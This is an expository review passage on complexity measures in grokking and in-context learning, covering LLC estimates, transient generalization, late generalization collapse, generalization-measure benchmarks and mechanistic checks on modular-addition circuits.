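In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tracked a single run of a much smaller network, with about 4,300 weights, on the same task. The LLC rose early and then declined smoothly, without a clear step at generalization. Their own measure, the effective number of features, dropped sharply at that point. To compute it, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a learned dictionary. They then take the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activation, the same formula as for effective rank.

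The two measures had a correlation of 0.91 across the run, which Bereska and colleagues take as a sign that the feature count measures complexity. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that mostly decline during training will be correlated. The difference in timing is more informative, since it suggests the LLC is the less precise marker of when this network generalized.

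### When curvature and the LLC part ways

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all weights. The trace and the LLC rose and fell together until the network generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued training, influenced by weight decay, was simplifying the network while making the loss steeper along the directions it still used.

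The sampler's pull towards its starting point, of strength γ, offers another explanation. With perfect sampling, a direction with second derivative h adds

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, instead of the full ½. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5. At these settings, a gently curved direction adds about 3h, so the estimate is roughly three times the trace if every direction is gentle. A steep direction adds almost ½ however steep it gets, while the trace keeps growing.

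Suppose 1,000 directions each have a second derivative of 0.01. The trace is 10 and the estimate is about 28. If 20 of them then steepen to 1 and the remaining 980 flatten to 0.0001, the trace doubles to 20 and the estimate drops to about 9. The exact coefficient is 500 in both cases, because no direction is completely flat.

The late divergence could therefore come from curvature concentrating in fewer directions, with no change in the exact LLC. That would still be a kind of simplification and useful to detect, but the theorems are about the exact LLC.

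### Formulas that give the wrong order

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the exact LLC of their network, which can be used to test the idea that a lookup table is complex and a general rule is simple. The network has K hidden neurons. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights, one for every possible value of each input, and p outgoing weights.

The analysis of the memorizing stage treats the incoming weights as frozen at their random starting values, so only the outgoing weights can move. The analysis of the general stage lets all the weights move and assumes that the neurons have no special relation to one another. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so each neuron has 3p − 1 directions in weight space that affect the output.

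| Stage | Weights that can move | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Outgoing only | between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| General | All | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The general solution comes out at least three times as complex as the memorizing one, but the account requires it to be simpler. For this network, the memorizing value is the upper end of its range. The 1,024 random neurons produce 1,024 independent patterns over the table's 2,809 pairs, and each pattern has 53 outgoing weights.

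The formulas give this order largely because they let different weights vary. The memorizing formula counts 53 directions per neuron and the general one counts 158. A fair comparison would vary the same weights in both solutions.

Cullen and colleagues call the general value a reference point and note that a trained network may use fewer than K distinct neurons, in which case the smaller number replaces K. Each distinct neuron adds 79 to the coefficient, so the general value would be below 27,136 with at most 343 distinct neurons, and below 2,783 with at most 35.

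Thirty-five neurons can't fit the whole table exactly under the loss Cullen and colleagues used, because an exact fit requires at least 52 independent output patterns. A count below 343 is possible, since the construction of Morwani and colleagues needs only 4(p − 1) = 208 neurons. But Cullen and colleagues never measured how many distinct neurons their networks used. They argue that their wider networks are not just smaller ones with redundant neurons added, which makes a large reduction less plausible.

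Leaving the spare neurons out of the count is also questionable. Suppose a spare neuron has zero outgoing weights but keeps its random incoming ones. Changing any of its 53 outgoing weights changes the network's outputs, so by the same counting method the neuron adds 26.5. With 343 working neurons and 681 spare ones of this kind, the total is about 45,000 instead of 27,000. Counted this way, the rule's total is never below the memorizing value, however the neurons are divided between working and spare.

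The general formula assumes the network could receive any input, so it also counts parameter changes that don't affect the outputs on this task's inputs. Modular addition has only 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 output values in total. The coefficient of a generic solution is half the number of independent parameter directions that change these values, so it can't exceed about 74,400, but the formula gives 80,896.

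On the training pairs alone, the LLC's limit is about 29,800. The network has far more weights than training outputs, so a typical perfect fit would reach this limit whether it used a table or a rule. For the LLC to fall, the rule's weights must have some structure that creates extra flat directions. The regular waves of the trigonometric solution may well do this, but the formulas assume neurons without such structure.

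### Comparing networks of different widths

Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew linearly with both p and K, as their general formula predicts. They couldn't check the formula's absolute value because changing only the sampler's settings moved the estimate for the same trained network by orders of magnitude.

Networks of every tested width K generalized, but doubling K roughly doubled the final LLC estimate. No fixed LLC cutoff could therefore separate general algorithms from lookup tables across widths, because a sufficiently wide network that generalizes would exceed it.

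The estimates didn't grow in the same way in other networks. Panickssery and Vaintrob found slightly higher estimates in larger networks, but the increase was much less than proportional to network size. Shirodkar and Narayanan's transformers had average estimates of 821, 517, 666 and 627 at widths 32, 64, 128 and 256.

The transformer figures are not fully comparable, because Shirodkar and Narayanan tuned the sampler separately for each width. The pull had strength 1,000 at the two smaller widths and 300 at the two larger ones, and a stronger pull lowers the estimate. Widths 128 and 256 shared the same settings, and the average fell by only 6% from one to the other. This is better evidence of a flat relation than the comparison across all four widths.

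At width 128, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 80 across random seeds. Longer sampling reduced it only to 76, so most of the variation came from differences between the trained networks rather than from sampling noise.

### Tests that a simple count can pass

Estimates of the local learning coefficient can be checked against known values in the small linear models of Shirodkar and Narayanan, but not in modular addition. The estimates in the linear models were accurate on average, but individual ones ranged from 61% to 103% of the true value. With the settings that gave this average, the rank correlation between estimated and true coefficients was only 0.72. Settings with a stronger pull toward the trained weights gave a near-perfect correlation, but the product of middle width and target rank correlated slightly better with the true coefficients.

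That product requires no sampling and contains no information about the particular weights that training found. The same control would be useful for grokking curves, where the number of training steps or the weight norm might track generalization as closely as the local learning coefficient does.

There was a larger problem with a second set of linear models, each with three weight matrices. For the wider models, the theoretical coefficient is 200 regardless of width, but the estimates were between about 4 and 7, and they rose by 37% as the width increased from 32 to 128. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the mismatch to the difference between the local coefficient at the trained weights and the global coefficient. But the local coefficient at any optimum is at least as large as the global one, so if training reached an optimum, the estimates must be far too low.

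New settings lowered the values further, to between 0.01 and 0.08 in one calibration. The ranking of the models did not change, and wider models always scored higher. A ranking can therefore stay the same across settings and still reflect a shared bias.

Shirodkar and Narayanan also followed 30 networks as they grokked sparse parity. The estimated LLC stayed on a plateau while the smallest singular value of the activations fell by about seven orders of magnitude. The sampler settings in that experiment failed the researchers' later quality check, so the plateau could be a result of poor settings, or it could mean that the LLC does not track grokking on some tasks. The researchers had found settings that passed but had not yet repeated the 30 runs with them.

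## When training moves from the general rule to the table

In grokking, a network stores its training examples first and learns a rule later. Transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks can do the reverse, learning a general rule first and later replacing it with a stored list of those tasks. Their complexity can rise during this change, and that can be the right response to the data.

### Inferring a task or recognizing it

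*In-context learning* is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations may then translate a fourth.

To study this ability, researchers draw a fixed set of tasks at random and train a transformer on sequences that each come from one of them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a simple version called Balls & Urns. Each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the transformer has to predict the next colour from the draws so far. There are two good ways to do this:

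- The *generalizing predictor* counts the colours, adds one to each count and converts the counts to proportions. With eight colours and three red balls in eight draws, it gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(8 + 8), or 25%. This works for any urn.
- The *memorizing predictor* has a table of the training urns. It calculates how likely each urn is to have produced the draws, then averages the urns' mixtures using those likelihoods as weights. If the draws clearly point to a stored urn with 40% red balls, it gives red 40%. For a new urn, it can only offer a blend of the old ones.

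This table holds tasks, not training sequences, so the memorizing predictor does well on new sequences from the urns in its table. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) therefore consider "memorising" misleading and call the predictor specialised. The predictor resembles a lookup solution only in that it fails on tasks outside its table.

Every training sequence comes from one of the stored urns, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average loss on such sequences. Yet transformers often learn the generalizing predictor first.

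Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks, using Balls & Urns, linear regression and a classification problem. With few tasks, the transformers soon behaved like the memorizing predictor. With many tasks, they stayed close to the generalizing predictor in training runs of ordinary length. With an intermediate number, they approached the generalizing predictor and then moved to the memorizing one, so their performance on new tasks improved and later got worse. Researchers call this *transient generalization*.

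### The point where the table pays for itself

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. To measure complexity, they wrote each predictor as a Python program, removed the comments, added any table the program needs, and compressed the result with four standard compressors. They used the size of the smallest file, in bits, as the complexity. The memorizing program grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing one stays the same size. These sizes are for idealized programs, so they don't depend on the weights that training finds.

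Loss can be expressed in bits too. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) shows that the next-token losses over a sequence add up to the length of a prequential code for it. A predictor's total description length is then the bits for its program plus the bits for the data, as in a two-part code.

Suppose the generalizing predictor takes 1,000 bits and has a loss of 2.0 bits per prediction, while the memorizing one takes 21,000 bits and has a loss of 1.9. These numbers are invented.

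| Predictions | Total bits, generalizing | Total bits, memorizing | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 40,000 | generalizing |
| 100,000 | 201,000 | 211,000 | generalizing |
| 200,000 | 401,000 | 401,000 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 2,001,000 | 1,921,000 | memorizing |

The table requires an extra 20,000 bits once but saves 0.1 bits on every prediction, so it uses fewer bits in total after 200,000 predictions. These transformers, unlike those in grokking runs, receive newly generated sequences at every step, so longer training means more data, which favours the memorizing predictor.

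In the weight-norm analysis of critical dataset size, more data favored the general rule because each new example added an entry to the table. Here, more data favors the table, since new sequences come from the same tasks and the table stays the same length while its savings add up.

Adding tasks delays the switch because the table gets longer and its advantage per prediction shrinks. Recognizing one of D urns adds at most log₂ D bits to the memorizing predictor's loss per sequence, a limit that rises from 2 bits for 4 urns to 12 bits for 4,096. The generalizing predictor has to estimate the mixture from scratch, which adds a loss that doesn't depend on D. If doubling the tasks in the example doubled the table's extra length to 40,000 bits and halved its advantage to 0.05 bits per prediction, the switch would come after 800,000 predictions, four times as late.

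### Fitting the trade-off to transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues use a more flexible version of this comparison. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and K_M and K_G are the two compressed sizes. α reflects how much less efficiently a network uses its data than an ideal learner does, β adjusts the penalty for complexity, and γ sets the scale of the loss term. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula reduces to the plain comparison in the example. With α = 0.5, four times as much evidence takes 16 times as many steps.

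Converting the log-odds to a probability gives the weight of the memorizing predictor in a blend of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues compared this blend with the transformers' outputs in 72 experimental conditions, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted α, β and γ on 80% of the combinations of task count and training time. The blend explained an average of 97% of the variance in the outputs on linear regression and agreed with 92% of the outputs on classification. In Balls & Urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

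The formula also predicted that the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. Balls & Urns runs of up to 10 million steps broadly confirmed this, but the last two switching times deviated from the predicted curve as progress towards memorizing slowed.

This close fit is weaker evidence for the complexity measure itself. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily, so raw bit counts don't predict the switch. In three of the classification conditions, the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size, but the transformers were strongly biased toward memorizing when there were few items. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five. Evidently, a short Python program is not always easy for a transformer to implement. The penalty also depends on the network, since wider transformers had a smaller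 β and memorized more.

Cagnetta and Christensen derive the amount of data needed in Balls & Urns without fitting any parameters. A set of D urns with K colours has D(K − 1) free parameters. Learning them from N sequences takes about ½D(K − 1) log N of information, which has the same form as the λ log n term in singular learning theory. The memorizing predictor therefore emerges only once the number of training tokens exceeds roughly D × K, or about 16,000 for 512 urns and 32 colours. The amount of data the generalizing predictor needs doesn't depend on D, so it emerges first when there are enough urns. One-layer transformers followed both predictions.

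In this theory the required data grows in proportion to the number of urns, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than that. Both can be right, because Cagnetta and Christensen varied the size of a fixed training set, tuned the training settings and used the best checkpoint, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns from a continuing supply of new data.

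### The LLC on the way to the specialized solution

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of switch using the local learning coefficient (LLC). Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers that turns an input x into an output y, with some noise. A sequence contains 16 pairs of x and y, and the transformer predicts each y from the earlier pairs. The general solution is *ridge regression*, which finds the eight numbers that best fit the pairs so far, with a small penalty on large values. The specialized solution weights each task in a stored list by how well it fits those pairs, like the memorizing predictor for urns.

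Two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps without weight decay, ended near the specialized solution when trained on up to 128 tasks and near ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression, then moved toward the specialized solution. Their loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128, then rose.

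The explanation of Carroll and colleagues rests on the free-energy trade-off, under which a more complex solution with a lower loss wins once there is enough data. They expected three cases:

| Number of tasks | Specialized solution compared with ridge | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| Few | much lower loss, lower LLC | straight to the specialized solution |
| Intermediate | lower loss, higher LLC | ridge first, then the specialized solution |
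| Many | slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | ridge throughout the run |

The LLC estimates for the finished transformers partly fit this account. They were below the level for ridge regression when there were few tasks, rose with the number of tasks, and crossed that level at about the point where transient generalization began. Above 32 tasks they stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected and which may mean that the transformers only approximated the specialized solution. The lowest estimates are the least certain, because the sampler hadn't fully settled for the finished transformers with few tasks. With many tasks, no transformer reached the specialized solution, so it is an assumption that this solution has a higher LLC there.

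The LLC was harder to interpret during training. In some runs with intermediate numbers of tasks, it jumped around when loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the transformer was moving from a simple solution to a complex one. In runs with somewhat more tasks, the jump was small or absent. The LLC also fell late in training in every run, even when the transformer had an unlimited supply of tasks and so no list to memorize. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this fall reflects a collapse of some internal weights, which an earlier study observed in similar transformers.

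They also point out that this trade-off doesn't explain grokking, where the network moves to a simpler solution with the same training loss.

### What loss and complexity leave out

The speed of learning also affects which solution a network reaches. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers went straight from a crude early rule to memorizing. With more, they learned the best general rule first. When the researchers slowed the learning of one part of the general circuit, this threshold roughly doubled. The change affected neither the loss nor the complexity of the finished solutions, so a trade-off between the two can't account for the shift.

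Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the two predictors are competing solutions. They write the specialized solution for linear regression as a sum of polynomial terms and show that the simplest terms alone come close to ridge regression. So a learner that picks up simple terms first will generalize for a while, but only because it hasn't finished learning the table.

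Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalized and then memorized. When the tasks were chosen so that their third- and fourth-order statistics matched those of a normal distribution, the transformers kept generalizing throughout training. The table had 256 entries in both cases, and differences in the loss of the ideal memorizing predictor were too small to explain the delay. A formula based on the table's length and its advantage in loss would have predicted nearly the same switching time for both.

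It is also unclear whether networks always end up using the table. The free-energy formula implies that they do, but the transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and differences between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even transformers that generalized after 100,000 steps were slowly moving closer to the memorizing predictor, which suggests too little training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their network could never memorize more than about 7,000 chains, and suggest that capacity sets this limit. They extrapolated the estimate from smaller numbers of chains, where the delay before memorization grew as chains were added.

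### Reading a rise or a fall

A fall in a complexity measure shows that a solution has become simpler, but not that a general rule has replaced a lookup table. The LLC fell late in training both in transformers that had settled on ridge regression, the general rule, and in those that had specialized. A low LLC does not identify a general rule either, because the specialized solution for a few tasks had a lower estimated LLC than ridge regression.

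A rise in measured complexity can mean that the network has seen enough data to justify a longer description. This change makes the network more accurate on the tasks it trained on and less accurate on new ones, and the measure can't be used to predict which kind it will face later.

To judge the rise in complexity, we need to know the losses of both solutions and the amount of data. In the invented example, the memorizing predictor always takes 20,000 more bits to describe than the generalizing one. After 50,000 predictions it has saved only 5,000 bits on the data, so the simpler rule is still the better description. After a million, the memorizing predictor has saved 100,000 bits, five times its extra length, and is the better description.

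## Comparing the measures on the same training runs

Most grokking experiments track one or two measures through a run and stop soon after the network generalizes. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) computed five measures on the same run and kept training for much longer. The network eventually lost much of its test accuracy. Prakash and Martin report that only one of the five measures, which Martin had helped develop, clearly detected this drop.

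### Networks that grok and then get worse

Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer ReLU network, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps. They set the initial weights to eight times their usual size and used no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps, then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late drop *anti-grokking*. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped only slightly and stayed near its peak.

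Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found a similar drop in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% after grokking and 68% after the collapse. Both networks stayed above chance, which is 10% on digits and less than 1% on addition, so neither had become a pure lookup solution, although the paper describes them as falling back to chance.

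This differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues found, because the training set never shrank. The MNIST run also had no weight decay to favour a lookup table with a smaller weight norm. The paper doesn't state the weight decay for the addition run, but that run may have used some, since the very similar transformers of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without some form of regularization.

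The addition network used three frequencies. They accounted for 28% of the embedding's strength before grokking, 89% after it and 12% after the collapse. But in the average outputs, the strongest frequency had about 48 times as much power after the collapse as at the peak. The network probably still contained the rule, with something else overriding it on many pairs.

*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less permanent loss of accuracy. After two-layer transformers trained with a weight decay of 0.001 had generalized on modular arithmetic, their test accuracy swung repeatedly between about 100% and less than 5%. Someone who looked at only one late checkpoint could therefore mistake a brief dip for a lasting collapse. Rescaling every gradient to a fixed size largely removed the swings.

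### Five measures through one collapse

Three of the measures came from Golechha. *Activation sparsity* is the share of neuron outputs below a small threshold. *Approximate local circuit complexity* is the change in the network's output probabilities after setting a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero. *Absolute weight entropy* is the sum of −|w| ln |w| over all weights. The table shows how these measures, the weight norm and the heavy-tail exponent behaved in the MNIST run.

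| Measure | As the network generalized | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | rose | kept rising |
| Activation sparsity | rose, with a small dip near peak accuracy | kept rising |
| Absolute weight entropy | fell | fell sharply |
| Approximate circuit complexity | reached a low level | stayed low |
| Heavy-tail exponent, averaged over two layers | fell from 4.0 to 2.9 | fell to 1.1 |

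The dip in sparsity also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing, so the dip didn't predict a collapse. The norm may be more informative than it appears in the table. In a repeat with rescaled weights, its average changed little with grokking, from 17.5 before to 16.8 after, but rose to 27.6 during the collapse.

### The heavy-tail exponent

The exponent α is calculated from the squared singular values of a weight matrix, divided by the number of rows. In many trained layers, the largest of these values follow a power law, in which values of size x become rarer in proportion to x^(−α). Very large values are therefore more common when α is low. The share of values in this tail that are more than ten times its starting point is 10^(−(α−1)), which is 10% for α = 2 and 0.1% for α = 4.

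In the theory that Martin and others developed, layers with α above about 5 or 6 are close to random, an α of 2 is ideal, and anything lower indicates overfitting. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change α, which is an advantage over the norm. But the estimate of α is very sensitive to where the tail starts. Martin's software, WeightWatcher, chooses that point automatically.

On addition, the average exponent was 4.10 before grokking, 2.02 after it and 3.89 after the collapse. As accuracy fell, the average rose away from 2, whereas on MNIST it dropped. An average near 4 could therefore come from a network that hadn't grokked yet or from one that had already collapsed. Single layers have no common cutoff either, since the first layer of the MNIST network had an exponent of 3.6 at peak accuracy and the collapsed transformer's embedding had one of 3.57.

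It is also unclear whether the exponent gives any warning of a loss of accuracy. According to the 2025 paper, it fell below 2 just before and during the loss on MNIST, but according to the 2026 paper, this happened just after.

The 2026 paper relies mainly on *correlation traps* instead. To find them, WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix and looks for squared singular values far above the range that random matrix theory predicts. The transformer had no traps before the collapse and an average of 4.9 per layer after it. On MNIST, though, one or two traps per layer also appeared with weight decay, even though accuracy barely fell. For the run without weight decay, the first paper lists one trap in each of two layers at peak accuracy, but the second lists none.

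Shuffling preserves only the sizes of the weights, so a trap can come from a few very large weights. The collapsed MNIST network had a first-layer weight of about −14.8. The size of the largest weight might be just as good a signal, and it is much easier to compute.

Prakash and Martin were testing their own measures, and they ran the competing measures only on MNIST. The collapse is an important finding, but the evidence that their exponent detects it best is weaker.

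### What absolute weight entropy responds to

Golechha found that absolute weight entropy stayed flat while a network overfit MNIST and fell sharply as the network generalized. The pattern was the same whether the norm fell or an added loss term made it rise. The entropy also fell in a network trained on film reviews. Golechha takes these results as evidence that the entropy follows generalization more closely than the norm does.

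The formula suggests another explanation. The weights don't add up to 1, so this isn't a true entropy. A weight's contribution is largest when its size is about 0.37:

| Size of the weight | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.39 |

The total can therefore fall because weights shrink towards zero or because they grow past 0.37. It could fall in both of Golechha's MNIST set-ups even if it measures nothing about the rule. The same property may explain the sharp fall during the later collapse, because a single weight of −14.8 contributes about −40, which cancels the contributions of more than 170 weights of size 0.1.

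The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is limited too. On addition modulo 97, they compared ordinary training with two methods that modify the gradients. Their own method reached 95% test accuracy after 900 steps, against 1,650 for ordinary training, and had lower absolute weight entropy. But every method generalized, so the comparison doesn't show how the entropy behaves in a network that only memorizes.

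They rely more on the same formula applied to gradients. Its value rose during memorization and fell during generalization. When gradients are small, this value depends mostly on their size, so it may measure little more than how strongly the loss is still changing the weights.

Activation sparsity has a similar problem because weight decay affects it. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the share of inactive neurons fell during memorization and then rose, and the rise began earlier with stronger decay. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) links rising sparsity to weight decay combined with the size of the initial weights. With ordinary initial weights and no decay, sparsity didn't change and the network didn't grok.

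### Large-scale tests

Researchers studying image classifiers found these problems before anyone had described grokking. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter showed that some norm-based bounds on test error grow as the training set gets larger, even though the error itself shrinks.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Its main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings. It used rank correlations to check whether networks with higher measured complexity also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

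The table gives the average correlation when only one setting changes. The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network and sums the results, so rescaling neighbouring ReLU layers by factors that cancel doesn't change it. The sharpness measure is based on the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that damages training accuracy.

| Setting changed | Weight norm | Path norm | Sharpness |
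|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimizer | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| All networks together | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The weight norm moved in the wrong direction when dropout or width changed. The overall scores can also make a measure look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure consisting only of the network's depth would score 0.36 overall, almost as much as the path norm. Its average score over the seven separate settings was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the path norm.

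*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that even such averages hide failures. It compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst case. For every measure, there was at least one kind of change under which it always predicted the wrong direction for generalization. All the measures did poorly when network width or depth changed.

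Later studies found the same weakness in other measures. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) tested a geometric measure of the path that weights take during training. In some cases, the measure was no longer related to the generalization gap once the analysis accounted for the training settings. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) found that several measures that did well on average were unreliable when the learning rate changed, but more reliable when weight decay changed.

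In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer image classifier on pictures of clothing. With a small training set, the path norm was about 100,000 under stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it to at least 100,000. Test error barely changed across these settings. They also proved that a suitable training schedule can make the weights of some normalized networks grow indefinitely while leaving their outputs identical at every step.

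Zhang and Louis found that the complexity term in a leading bound based on compressed networks hardly changed as the training set grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had more success with the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. But this probability depends only on the architecture and the data, so it would be the same before and after grokking and couldn't distinguish a lookup solution from a general algorithm.

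### Controls that a measure should pass

These failures suggest six controls for anyone who proposes a complexity measure as a sign that a network has learned a rule:

- Train other networks on random labels with the same regularization. Weight decay can lower the norm and rank of a memorizing network too.
- Compare networks with the same weight norm. Absolute weight entropy can change just because the weights grow or shrink.
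- Compare the measure with a naive size proxy, such as depth or width. Depth alone nearly matched the path norm, and width times target rank slightly outperformed the LLC estimates on small linear models.
- Use several random seeds. Some of the memorizing transformers of Varma and colleagues needed less norm than general ones.
- Keep training after the network generalizes. Absolute weight entropy fell both when MNIST accuracy rose and when it collapsed, and the embedding's rank at grokking was typically about three times its final value.
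- Change the architecture and the optimizer. The path norm changed a millionfold with the optimizer, and the heavy-tail exponent moved in opposite directions in two architectures. Chou and colleagues note that *local complexity*, which measures how finely a network divides its input space, needs new settings for each architecture.

No measure has passed all six. The table shows the position for the four main ones.

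| Control | Weight norm | Effective rank | Description length | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels or another memorizing control | run; the groups overlapped | run; rank also fell in memorizing networks | run for block decomposition, which stayed high; not run for the bzip2 method | run on finished networks, with higher estimates for tables; not run during training |
| Matched norm | not applicable | run; rank fell at a fixed norm | not run | not run |
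| Naive size proxy | run on image classifiers; depth did better | not run | not run | run on linear models; the proxy did slightly better |
| Several seeds | run | run | run | run |
| Training through a late collapse | run; no clear signal on MNIST | not run | not run | not run |
| New architecture or optimizer | run; the direction sometimes reversed | run; LayerNorm changed the timing | run for depth; the timing held | run for width; results differed between architectures |

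*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* estimated description length with a block-decomposition measure, which dropped as test accuracy rose in both a 2-layer transformer and the 48-layer one. Changing the precision or block size changed the score but not when it dropped.

Absolute weight entropy and the heavy-tail exponent still lack a random-label control. The exponent passes part of the matched-norm test by definition, because uniform rescaling doesn't affect it.

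The largest gap is in training that continues through a late collapse in accuracy, where results exist only for the norm. Filling it would take fairly little compute. The 10-million-step MNIST run took about 11 hours on a modest graphics card, and its saved checkpoints could be used to compute effective rank, compressed size and the LLC through the same collapse.

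## Checking a measure against the circuit

Even if a complexity measure passes every control, it may show only that a network has become simpler. *Mechanistic confirmation* is evidence that the network computes a stated algorithm, obtained by analysing a circuit and intervening on it. It can reveal a rule while test accuracy is still poor. But it takes far more work than computing a norm, and researchers using it have reached conflicting conclusions about the same kind of network.

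### Finding the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in their network with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Each coordinate of the embedding has 113 values, one for each input number. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appeared in these values with more than negligible strength, and later layers made significant use of five of them. The matrix that turns hidden neurons into answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

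Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the loss, because waves in the weights don't prove that the network uses them. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the part of the hidden activations that lies along the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting that part instead raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

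### Restricted and excluded loss

They then made similar deletions at checkpoints from earlier in training. They wrote the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of two-dimensional waves and computed two losses:

- *Restricted loss* keeps a constant and the 20 components that belong to the five frequencies, and deletes everything else. It falls as the rule becomes able to answer without help from the table.
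- *Excluded loss* deletes the five frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs, where it rises as the network's answers come to depend on the rule.

There is no reason to expect a lookup table's strength to be concentrated at these frequencies. If it were spread evenly over all 12,769 components, deleting 20 of them would remove less than 0.2% of the total.

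| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Training loss also stayed flat during circuit formation, even as the training answers came to depend more on the rule and less on the table.

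Both losses require the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can compute them before the outcome is known. If the network built a circuit that used other frequencies and later abandoned it, restricted loss would miss that circuit and excluded loss would misclassify it as memorization. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures can't predict when a network will grok.

### When the network discovers the rule

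The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, when the network was removing its lookup table after the general algorithm had formed. Using the sharp drop to date the algorithm's formation would therefore place it up to 8,000 epochs too late. The earlier, gentler fall coincides with circuit formation, but the norm alone can't show this, because weight decay also shrinks the weights of memorizing networks.

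Even a measure aimed at the right structure can detect it late. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how unevenly the weights were spread over the frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The coefficient rose sharply only during cleanup, probably because remnants of the lookup table had kept some weight on the other frequencies until then.

Rank curves can be later still, since Truong found that the embedding finished compressing at least 10,000 steps after generalization. Truong also cites Sivasankar's measure of how closely the parts of a Fourier circuit are synchronized, which on modular addition reached its final level an average of about 1,700 steps before grokking. A rank curve and a synchronization curve from the same run could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether structure comes before or after generalization.

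### Two procedures with the same circles

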